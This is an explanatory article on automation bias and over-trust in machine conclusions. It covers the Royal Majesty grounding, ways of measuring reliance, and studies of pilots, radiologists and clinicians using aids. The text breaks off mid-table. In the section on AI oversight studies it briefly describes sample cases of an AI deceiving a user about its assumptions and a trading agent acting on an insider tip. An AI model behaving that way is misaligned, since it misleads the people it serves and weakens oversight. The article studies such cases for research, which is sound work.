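# Over-trust in machine conclusions and the decline of human scrutiny

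## What is over-trust in a machine's conclusion?

Over-trust in machine conclusions is the habit of accepting what an automated system reports, diagnoses or recommends without checking it against other evidence. Accident investigators and psychologists first worried about it in aviation in the 1970s. Researchers have since studied it on ships' bridges, in hospitals and, more recently, among users of language models. It is hard to study outside the laboratory because a good system is seldom wrong. For months or years, someone who checks nothing may get the same results as someone who checks everything, and the difference shows only when something goes badly wrong.

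### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. At 22:25 the next day, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, a sandbank about ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was injured, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage.

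An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track. It took its position from a GPS receiver and showed that position on a map laid over the radar screen. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna separated from its connector. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do, and estimated each new position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. That method ignores wind and current, so the autopilot made no correction as a steady wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways for a day and a half.

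The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second and displaying the letters SOL and DR, smaller than the rest of the text, on a screen about three inches high in the chart room behind the officers' console. It also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so the map looked the same. The remaining safeguard was an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot made its estimate by dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log that the receiver was now using, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly until the ship reached the shoal.

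The officers also had Loran-C, an older radio navigation system that uses stations on land. It was working, and at the site of the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship must have been by then. The Board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The second officer, who had the watch when the ship grounded, said it was not his practice to check the GPS against Loran-C.

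Around 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he assumed it was the right one because the GPS showed the ship on track. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles to the west. The second officer took over at 20:00 and never found the next buoy in the lane. When the captain asked about it, the second officer said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

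Meanwhile his lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water dead ahead, none of which belonged in a deep-water traffic lane. He acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He had set his radar to a range of six miles; at twelve it would have shown the island. The depth alarm was set to zero, its harbour setting. At the usual three metres, it might have given him up to 40 minutes' warning.

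The master also telephoned, visited the bridge, and looked at both the map and the chart on which his officers had plotted the ship's position by hand every hour. But the officers took those positions from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the map. The chart and the map therefore agreed, but the hourly plotting did not verify the ship's position.

The officers' trust in the equipment was only one cause of the grounding. The Board's finding of probable cause begins with their "overreliance" on the automated bridge, but it also includes the cruise line's failure to train them, the faulty design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's inaction despite several cues. The Board also judged that the ship probably would not have grounded with better-designed automation. Trust in machines can only partly explain the false report about the buoy, which was a lie to a superior.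 The evidence from one accident is also limited, because investigators studied this voyage only after it ended on a sandbank. The same habits had presumably done no harm on many earlier voyages, since the GPS had served the ship well for more than three years.

### The terms

A *decision aid* is a system that gives a person an alert, a diagnosis, an analysis or a recommendation, and leaves the decision to that person. On the Royal Majesty, the map and the position alarm were decision aids because they informed officers who could change course whenever they liked. The autopilot was more than a decision aid because it steered the ship. *Scrutiny* means comparing a machine's conclusion with other evidence or other explanations before accepting it. Copying GPS coordinates onto a chart resembled scrutiny, but it did not check them against another source, as reading the Loran-C would have done.

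*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output to make a decision instead of seeking out and weighing other information. *Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Officers on successive watches read coordinates off the GPS screen without noticing the letters SOL and DR beside them, which fits complacency. The second officer explained away a missing buoy because the map showed the ship on track, which fits automation bias.

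*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part. Complacency, according to the review, appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If complacency means monitoring a machine less than is warranted, identifying it requires knowing how much monitoring would have been enough. The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the term because investigators rarely know this.

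Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, someone types "form" for "from" and sends the letter with the mistake because the spell-checker did not underline it. On the Royal Majesty, the position alarm stayed silent and nobody suspected the GPS. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. For example, a driver passes a "road closed" sign because the navigation app has routed the car down that road. The Royal Majesty's second officer made this kind of error throughout the last two hours on watch by trusting the GPS despite red lights that contradicted it.

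*Over-reliance* is accepting a machine's wrong outputs, and *under-reliance* is rejecting its right ones. A family under-relies on a smoke alarm when it has gone off for burnt toast so often that they ignore it during a fire. Something similar may have happened on the same bridge. For months the GPS signal had dropped out now and then, and each time the receiver chirped and showed SOL and DR until the signal came back. The Board suspected that the officers had learned to pay these messages little attention. If so, they were under-relying on a correct warning from one part of the system while over-relying on wrong information from another.

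Over-reliance and automation bias can also occur separately. A doctor who checks a wrong recommendation against the patient's history, finds no problem and accepts it has over-relied on the machine, despite scrutinising its output. Another doctor may accept a correct recommendation without reading it. That doctor has made no error, but has let the machine's output replace their own judgement. A study that counts errors will detect only the first case.

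### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well, while reliance is what the person does with its output. Many researchers use questionnaires to find out whether people trust a machine too much, but the voyage gives several reasons to doubt that the answers would predict whether people check the machine's output.

The officers' testimony suggested to the Board that they thought the GPS was better than the other position instruments on board. The navigator and the chief officer said that they compared it with Loran-C from time to time, but the second officer said that he did not. All three might still have scored the same on a questionnaire about trust.

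Checking also takes effort, regardless of how much a person trusts the machine. The GPS and Loran-C receivers were both in the chart room, so an officer had to leave the console to compare them. If the two readings had been side by side at the console, he might have compared them every few minutes without trusting the GPS any less. The findings on competing tasks also suggest that checking depends on more than trust, because an operator's trust may stay constant through a watch while the attention left for monitoring varies. Conversely, a person who distrusts an instrument will still rely on it if there is nothing else to go by.

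People may also be mistaken about their own conduct. If asked whether they verified the ship's position, the officers could have sincerely answered that they did so every hour. Answering a question about a system in general also differs from deciding how to respond to a particular alert. In one simulator experiment, pilots shut down an engine on a false alert although they told interviewers that they would not do so. Trust is still relevant. The Board thought the officers may have stopped using two independent sources precisely because the GPS had proved so reliable, which is a claim about what they believed. Studies of over-trust therefore need to measure behaviour as well as belief.

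### Where the concern came from

Concern about over-trust in machines began in aviation. To explain why the Royal Majesty's officers had missed so much, the Board cited its earlier investigations of airline accidents in which pilots had failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight, including the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. In 1976 NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, began to collect confidential incident reports from people who worked in aviation. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) covered mid-April to mid-July of that year. The reporting program later defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may dull vigilance and is based on an unjustified belief that all is well with the system.

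Complacency was a rather thin explanation. An investigator who finds that a pilot did not look at an instrument, and then writes that the pilot was complacent, has not explained why the pilot didn't look. Earl Wiener, a specialist in human factors, questioned the term in a 1981 paper for a Flight Safety Foundation seminar, *Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?*, and called for experiments. The dispute has continued since his death. *Complacency*, an entry in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, reports critics' complaint that the word lacks a precise definition and gives an illusion of understanding what causes risk.

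In 1980 Wiener and Renwick Curry had already warned of primary/backup inversion, in which operators stop watching the primary indicator and wait for the backup alarm. The Board used this idea to explain the grounding of the Royal Majesty. The letters SOL and DR were the primary indication of trouble and the position alarm was the backup. Earlier signal losses had usually set off the alarm, so the officers had come to depend on it alone. The Board saw the same inversion in a Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit in 1987, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves.

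The term "automation bias" came from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who defined it in 1996 as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilantly seeking and processing information. Their definition moved the emphasis from monitoring to judgement. Unlike a complacent operator, who fails to look at the machine, one with automation bias may look at it constantly and fail to look at anything else. The Board cited their chapter a year later when it found that both officers had shown a bias towards the map display, and wrote that they had been "sailing the map display".

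STN Atlas had warned in its navigation manual for the autopilot that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in overseeing it. As a remedy, it proposed automating the oversight too in the next stage of development.

Since the 1990s, the concern has spread to other fields as they adopted automated aids. When medicine acquired software that proposes diagnoses and flags dangerous prescriptions, researchers began to ask whether doctors, like pilots, would follow it when it was wrong. Data analysts now let software choose and fit statistical models, and users of language models may hand over an entire question. The conclusions of these newer aids are often harder to check than a GPS position. The officers of the Royal Majesty knew that a Loran-C receiver, which also measured the ship's position, was a few steps away. A person who asks a language model to interpret a set of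 results often has no second instrument to consult, because the other evidence is scattered or has to be produced by doing the work again.

### Four claims

People who worry about over-trust commonly make four claims. The Royal Majesty case cannot settle any of them, though it seems at first to support them all.

In its plainest sense, over-trust means that people stop checking once a machine gives them a conclusion. Showing this requires comparing how much people check with and without the machine, and the accident shows only what the officers did with a map on the screen. Nobody knows how often they would have looked at the Loran-C, or out of the window, without it.

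The voyage suggests that experience does not protect against over-trust. The master had 32 years at sea and more than two on this bridge, while the second officer had 11 years at sea and six weeks on this ship, yet they read the map in the same way. But only the second officer had lookouts reporting lights to him, so the voyage does not show what the master would have done with those reports.

Another claim is that a machine's answer narrows the range of explanations a person considers. The chief officer had one hypothesis about his radar target, and it fitted. The second officer explained a missing buoy by blaming the radar, and his testimony gives no sign that he considered whether the ship was somewhere else. The display may have narrowed both men's thinking, or they may have settled on their first idea, as people ordinarily do whatever its source.

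The last claim is that human intuition is a useful check on a machine's conclusions. Intuition here means a judgement that comes from recognising a pattern, before the person can state the reasons. The second officer had sailed these lanes before and had seen the buoys each time, by eye and on radar, so an evening without one might have felt wrong to him before he could say why. If he had any such feeling, it did not make him investigate. The lookouts gave him more concrete evidence, because they had seen lights and shallow water. It is harder to say whether a hunch deserves weight without such evidence.

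## How is over-trust measured, and when is less checking the right choice?

We cannot tell from people's average accuracy whether they check the machine they use. Suppose two analysts each receive 1,000 conclusions from a program that is right 95% of the time. One accepts everything and gets 950 right. The other corrects 25 of the program's 50 errors but wrongly overturns 25 of its correct conclusions, and so also gets 950 right. Only the second analyst, however, has any chance of noticing if the program breaks down.

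### Accuracy on the machine's errors

Researchers can tell the two analysts apart by scoring them separately on the cases the machine got wrong and the cases it got right. The *catch rate* is a person's accuracy on the cases the machine got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses q₀ for the catch rate and q₁ for accuracy on the cases the machine got right. The analyst who accepts everything has a q₀ of zero and a q₁ of 100%, while the one who checks has a q₀ of 50% and a q₁ of about 97%.

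Shi and colleagues also measure two kinds of disagreement between the person and the machine. The *opportunity* is the share of all cases in which the human is right and the machine wrong, and the *risk* is the share in which the human is wrong and the machine right. For the analyst who checks, both are 2.5%. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would reach 97.5% accuracy, which is the machine's accuracy plus the opportunity.

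To detect over-trust, researchers have to compare people who saw the machine's output with people who did not. A low catch rate alone does not prove over-trust, because people and machines often find the same questions hard, and a person may make many of the same errors without seeing the machine's answers.

Shi and colleagues made this comparison on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, all related to overseeing AI systems. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and others tested facts or reasoning. The team recruited 416 paid raters through the research recruitment website Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, and their plurality vote counted as the human answer.

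In one condition the raters worked alone. In another they saw a panel of up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, written by Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet. The team listed the candidates in random order and left out the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply taking its top answer.

Overall accuracy barely moved. It was 62.5% for raters who worked alone and 61.7% for those who saw the panel. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the questions it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Per 1,000 questions, the figures work out roughly as follows:

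| Questions | Right when working alone | Right with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

The panel led raters to correct 56 fewer of Sonnet's mistakes and to get 48 more answers right where Sonnet was already right. That is a bad result for anyone who employs people to catch a model's mistakes, and it isn't visible in the overall figure of 61.7%.

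In the other form of assistance, iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini model split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong. The method was meant to draw on human judgement where the model was unsure, but on a dataset about cultural knowledge Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the rater nothing to answer, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

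### Why did a list of alternatives not help?

Raters seldom picked the right answer from a panel of candidates when Sonnet's favourite was wrong. Even when another candidate was right, those who picked from the panel chose it only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so random guessing would have done much better. The raters could not see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so rank cannot explain their choices. The rationales may have swayed them, because Sonnet presumably wrote a better case for the answer it preferred.

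One of the deception questions shows how this could happen. A user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the AI gave an answer that presumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI said it had no information about it. All three raters who worked alone correctly called this deceptive. The panel offered both the correct reading and "no", with the rationale for "no" that the AI had truthfully said it lacked the information. Two of the three raters who saw the panel answered "no".

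On another question, about a trading program that had used an insider tip, all three raters with the panel followed Sonnet's wrong answer, yet they reported less confidence than the raters who worked alone and answered correctly. A questionnaire about trust might have classed them as sceptical. Shi and colleagues picked these examples because assistance had changed the raters' answers, so the examples don't show how common the effect is.

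### How far can the comparison be trusted?

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, so they do not identify the effects of assistance. They ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot questions, all the unassisted answers came from 11 people, compared with 21 people for the panel and 43 for subtasks. If those 11 were unusually careful, assistance would look worse than it is. The team also could not afford to test both methods with both models, so any difference between the panel and the subtasks could come from the method or the model.

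Still, the raters with assistance did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they followed the model. A difference between the groups of raters does not easily explain this pattern, because less able raters would have done worse on all the questions.

The fall in q₀ probably misses some of the over-reliance, because the team defined the models' errors by the answers the models gave on their own, which were not always the advice the raters saw. On one set of factual questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting raters, and accuracy with the panel was 26.3 points lower than without it. A rater who copied a bad answer from that panel could lose marks on a question that the standalone model had got right.

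Small decisions about data can also reverse a result. On those factual questions, the unassisted group at first had about seven votes per question, and the other groups had three, because answers from an earlier collection had been left in. Larger committees vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful partly because fewer people had voted in those other groups. On the cultural questions, the software that read the answers discarded a quarter of the unassisted ratings because of their formatting, but almost none of the subtask ratings. This accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent advantage. Shi and colleagues found and corrected both mistakes.

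All of these measures need a known right answer. Even in a curated dataset, a label may be wrong for this purpose. In one transcript of an AI agent at work, raters had apparently over-relied on a model's verdict of "suspicious", but the agent had in fact done what the model described. Much of what people now ask of language models has no single right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) points out that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice decisions. The researchers asked 47 people to write about a short story, with or without an AI's suggestions, and measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion. People who saw a fully written answer produced text closer to it in wording and sentiment. The researchers had vetted the suggestions for accuracy, so this overlap measures influence, which may or may not be a mistake.

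### How much checking is enough?

Even a perfect measurement of the catch rate would not show whether a person should have checked more. Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" for this reason. An operator with several tasks cannot watch an automated system continuously and can only look at it now and then. How often to look depends on how quickly things can go wrong, how much each look takes away from other tasks, and how much harm a missed failure would do. An observer who balanced these optimally would still miss some failures. Moray argued that an investigator may infer complacency only if the operator looked less often than that observer would have.

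Suppose an operator has more urgent work than watching a certain gauge, so the best schedule is to check it once every ten minutes. If a failure does damage within four minutes, an operator who keeps to that schedule will see six failures in ten too late. An accident report on any of those six could truthfully say that the operator was not looking at the gauge, but it would be wrong to call the operator complacent.

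*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes such a standard for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare what people did with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model gave higher penalties to people with constantly reliable automation than to the others, which fits complacency. But a high penalty can come from looking too often as well as too seldom. The model also implied that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. That is surprising, since a more reliable machine would seem to need fewer looks, and a model with different penalties for looks and misses might well give another result.

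### The price of a check

Whether checking is worthwhile usually depends on how reliable the machine is. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of time or money and a missed error loses 50. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of its conclusions and the checker catches a share *k* of the errors, a check saves an average of *e* × *k* × 50. Checking is worthwhile when this exceeds 1, which means *e* must be greater than 1/(*k* × 50).

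For a checker who catches 60% of errors, the threshold is 1/(0.6 × 50), or 3.3%. They should check a machine that is wrong 5% of the time and may reasonably stop checking one that is wrong 2% of the time. For a checker who catches only 20%, the threshold rises to 10%. Weaker checkers therefore have less reason to check, although they may be the people a careful manager would most want to do the checking. At the catch rates Shi and colleagues measured for Sonnet's errors, the threshold would be about 5.5% for people working alone and 9.7% for people with the panel.

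The formula assumes that checking never introduces errors. If the checker who catches 60% of errors also overturns 2% of the machine's correct conclusions, and each of those mistakes also costs 50, the threshold nearly doubles to about 6.5%. This matters most when the machine is accurate, because more of its conclusions are correct and can be wrongly overturned.

People do seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues, as summarised by Welzel and Vincent, found that people relied less on an AI when verifying its recommendation took less mental effort than solving the task themselves. It is harder to establish whether they respond by the right amount, because the quantities they must weigh outside a laboratory are seldom as clear as 1 and 50.

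A more accurate machine also does not guarantee fewer errors, because the catch rate may fall as the machine improves. The number of errors left in 1,000 conclusions is the number the machine makes, multiplied by the share that the checker misses. At the same prices, three combinations compare as follows:

| Machine's accuracy | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors left after checking | Cost if people check everything | Cost if they check nothing |
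|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 100 | 40 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 10% | 50 | 45 | 3,250 | 2,500 |
| 97% | 20% | 30 | 24 | 2,200 | 1,500 |

A firm that replaces a 90% accurate machine with a 95% accurate one may end up with more errors if its staff check less carefully. If their catch rate drops from 60% to 10%, the errors left in every 1,000 cases rise from 40 to 45. The new machine leaves fewer errors only if staff catch more than 20% of its mistakes. A 97% accurate machine would leave 30 errors even if nobody checked its work, which is fewer than the 90% machine leaves when staff catch 60% of its mistakes.

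The case for not checking is stronger still when staff catch few errors. With the 95% machine, staff who catch one error in ten would save the firm money by not checking at all. The firm would pay for 50 errors instead of 45, but it would no longer pay for 1,000 checks that found five. At these prices, accepting the machine's conclusions unchecked would be the right choice, though an observer might call it complacent. If staff could raise their catch rate back to 60%, checking would save money again.

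### Following the machine in the right cases

The calculation treats every conclusion alike, but people can follow a machine in some cases and overrule it in others. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a formal account of how well people do this. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because it judges people in hindsight. Someone who follows advice that had a 90% chance of being right has decided sensibly even if the advice turns out to be wrong. The usual definition can also produce contradictions. When people with a machine do worse than the machine alone, they appear to be using it too little, yet most of their mistakes often come from accepting its errors.

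Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the probability of choosing the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, judges correctly how likely each is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected score. A person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than this decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. The rational decision-maker's expected score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the machine or always following the human, whichever is higher.

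A person's shortfall from the benchmark has two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the machine too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate them by calculating what the rational decision-maker would score if they had to follow the machine exactly as often as the person did. Reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ)/Δ and discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B)/Δ, where R is the benchmark, Rᵐ is this constrained score, B is the person's actual score and Δ is the gap between benchmark and baseline.

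Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about whether there is a tumour in 100 scans, and the program is right about 70 of them. An ideal judge could tell from the scans who was right each time and would score 100. A doctor who always follows the program scores 70, which is the baseline. A second doctor follows it 85 times, including all 70 times when it is right, and scores 85. This doctor's only loss is reliance loss, which comes from following the program too often. A third doctor follows it 70 times, as often as the ideal judge, but chooses the cases at random and scores about 58. This doctor's only loss is discrimination loss, which comes from following the program in the wrong cases. Judged only by how often they followed the program, the third doctor would seem to have appropriate reliance, but the patients would have done better if that doctor had always followed it.

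Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that most of the points they lost came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would hardly have improved their scores. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that always following it beat the participants in nearly every condition, and even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by also consulting the human.

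The analysis may exaggerate how much better people could have done. For their main results, Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark by treating each case as if its details revealed the right answer, which sets the standard too high. They report that a more conservative method supported the same conclusions. A more basic limit is that the framework assumes people form their own answer before they see the machine's, because it calculates reliance from cases where the two disagree. It therefore can't measure automation bias in its purest form, where people never work out an answer themselves.

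### What the arithmetic leaves out

The threshold for checking depends on the machine's error rate, and often checking is the only way to learn that rate. A machine that is wrong 3.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 90 checks without a mistake, even if the checker catches every error. A checker who catches only 60% of errors would need about 150 clean checks for the same assurance. Early checks are therefore useful partly because they help show how reliable the machine is, a benefit the formula leaves out. The error rate may also change after an update or when the machine meets unfamiliar cases, which is a reason to keep checking occasionally even when a machine has done well. People who stop checking altogether may also lose the skill to do it well.

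People also tend to get the same questions wrong as the model. Raters working alone answered 62.5% of all questions correctly, but only 36.7% of those Sonnet got wrong. An employer who judges a checker by their general ability will therefore overestimate how many of the model's errors they will catch, and a checker who has already seen the machine's answer may do worse still. Yet the human raters' errors overlapped less with each model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other, so a person may still be a better check on a model than a second model is. That difference is hard to use. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the human committee would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone, but across 260 ways of choosing automatically, Shi and colleagues found that even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

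A machine's errors can also be related to one another. The Royal Majesty's GPS gave good positions for years and then increasingly wrong ones for a day and a half, rather than wrong ones on a random 3% of occasions. A single comparison with the Loran-C late in the voyage could have exposed the whole run of errors, so it would have been worth far more than the formula allows for one check.

The figure of 50 for a missed error is an average, and very different risks can have the same average. If 99 missed errors in 100 do no harm and the last causes a loss of 5,000, the average is still 50 and the threshold for checking is still 3.3%. A large firm that can absorb the loss may be right to use that threshold. A ship's master cannot spread the loss from a grounding over thousands of voyages, and so has good reason to check more than the average suggests. The average is also easy to get wrong,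 because people usually estimate it from experience, which leaves out any disaster that has not happened yet. From their earlier voyages, the officers of the Royal Majesty could have concluded that a missed error did almost no harm.

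## Do trained experts accept wrong machine conclusions?

Unlike the raters in Shi and colleagues' comparison, who came from a recruitment website, pilots and radiologists have years of training in the tasks that machines now help them with. Many trained professionals still follow a machine aid when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this since the early 1990s by giving professionals an aid, arranging for it to be wrong, and counting how many follow it. It is harder to say how many of these errors the aid causes, because several of the best-known experiments had no group that worked without one.

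### Pilots

In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues put airline crews into a simulator with an engine emergency. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and filled in items by itself. Both versions pointed to the wrong action. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% took that action, compared with 25% of those with paper. The electronic group also discussed less information before deciding. The paper group shows that a bad checklist can mislead a crew without any automation, so only the 50-point difference is due to the electronic version. That figure is rough, because simulator studies rarely include many crews.

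In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator. At one point, a message falsely warned of an engine fire while the engine's other instruments read normal. Every pilot who faced the false alert shut the engine down, despite telling interviewers that a message alone would not be enough to justify doing so. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none.

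A pilot may be right to obey even a rather unreliable fire alarm, because an undetected fire can do so much harm. But checking the instruments takes a second or two, and the pilots themselves thought it necessary. Their false memories are more troubling, because most of these pilots would have told an airline that they had confirmed the fire.

Neither experiment shows how pilots would have done with no aid. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder included a group without one in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it stall, but the remedies are nearly opposite. For a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power; for a tail stall, the pilot pulls the nose up and may reduce power. In the experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a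 display that showed the icing condition, and nine had one that showed how to respond.

Both kinds of display helped pilots when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those without one. The harm was greatest with the display that gave commands, and when the pilots did not know that kind of icing well. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the other two, which is that a wrong aid can make trained people perform worse than they would without it.

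### Radiologists

*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues, describes a test in which twenty professional film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Software had marked suspicious areas, and the researchers had chosen the films so that it was wrong about half of the cancers. Another 19 readers later examined the same films without the software. They detected 46% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark, while the readers who used it detected 21%. Alberdi's team recruited the second group only after the first had produced unexpected results, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap.

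The software also marked healthy tissue, but these false prompts did not lead readers to call back more healthy women for tests, so readers made omission errors without any sign of extra commission errors. That makes sense, because readers can inspect and dismiss a false prompt, but a missing prompt gives them no reason to look. In *CAD in Mammography* (2008), however, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed readers' reports from an earlier trial, looking at individual features of the films, and found that readers were more likely to classify a harmless feature as cancer if it had a prompt. A count of final decisions could miss this effect.

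Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found that radiologists often made commission errors, accepting wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

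| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages compare films with right suggestions to films with wrong ones, not reading with an AI to reading without one, so they are not directly comparable with Alberdi's. Right suggestions presumably raised scores while wrong ones lowered them, and some of the 12 films may have been hard to rate anyway. But a few hard films can't explain drops of 37 to 60 points.

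Other radiologists have given AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas background information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists also treated an AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, when the two overlap. If a radiologist and an AI both see a tumour in the same scan, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same shadow may have misled both.

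This is compatible with Dratsch's result, because a radiologist can discount good predictions most of the time and still accept a bad one when it looks plausible. In Guo and colleagues' terms, such a radiologist performs worse both by following the machine too seldom and by following it in the wrong cases.

### Physicians with a language model

Language models can offer whole diagnoses rather than marks on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the original recommendations. For the other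 half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

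The effect on the altered cases was larger than the averages suggest. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on each altered one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the errors.

Even so, the gap between 84.9% and 73.3% does not measure over-reliance. Good advice helps, so a physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have scored lower, on average, than a colleague who received six good recommendations. The trial had no group without ChatGPT to show how much the good advice helped.

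*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians worked on up to six cases, either with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model gained almost nothing from it, either because they rejected much of its good advice or because they did not know how to get it.

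*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites two later trials in which physicians using AI outscored those using conventional resources, but neither trial showed that physicians with AI reliably did better than AI alone. It also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, even when the AI displayed a visual explanation.

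The clearest view of both effects together comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and then answers a clinical question with citations. Each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their mind. The researchers planted no errors. CORA made its own, and the published counts allow a reader to separate the two kinds of case:

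| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
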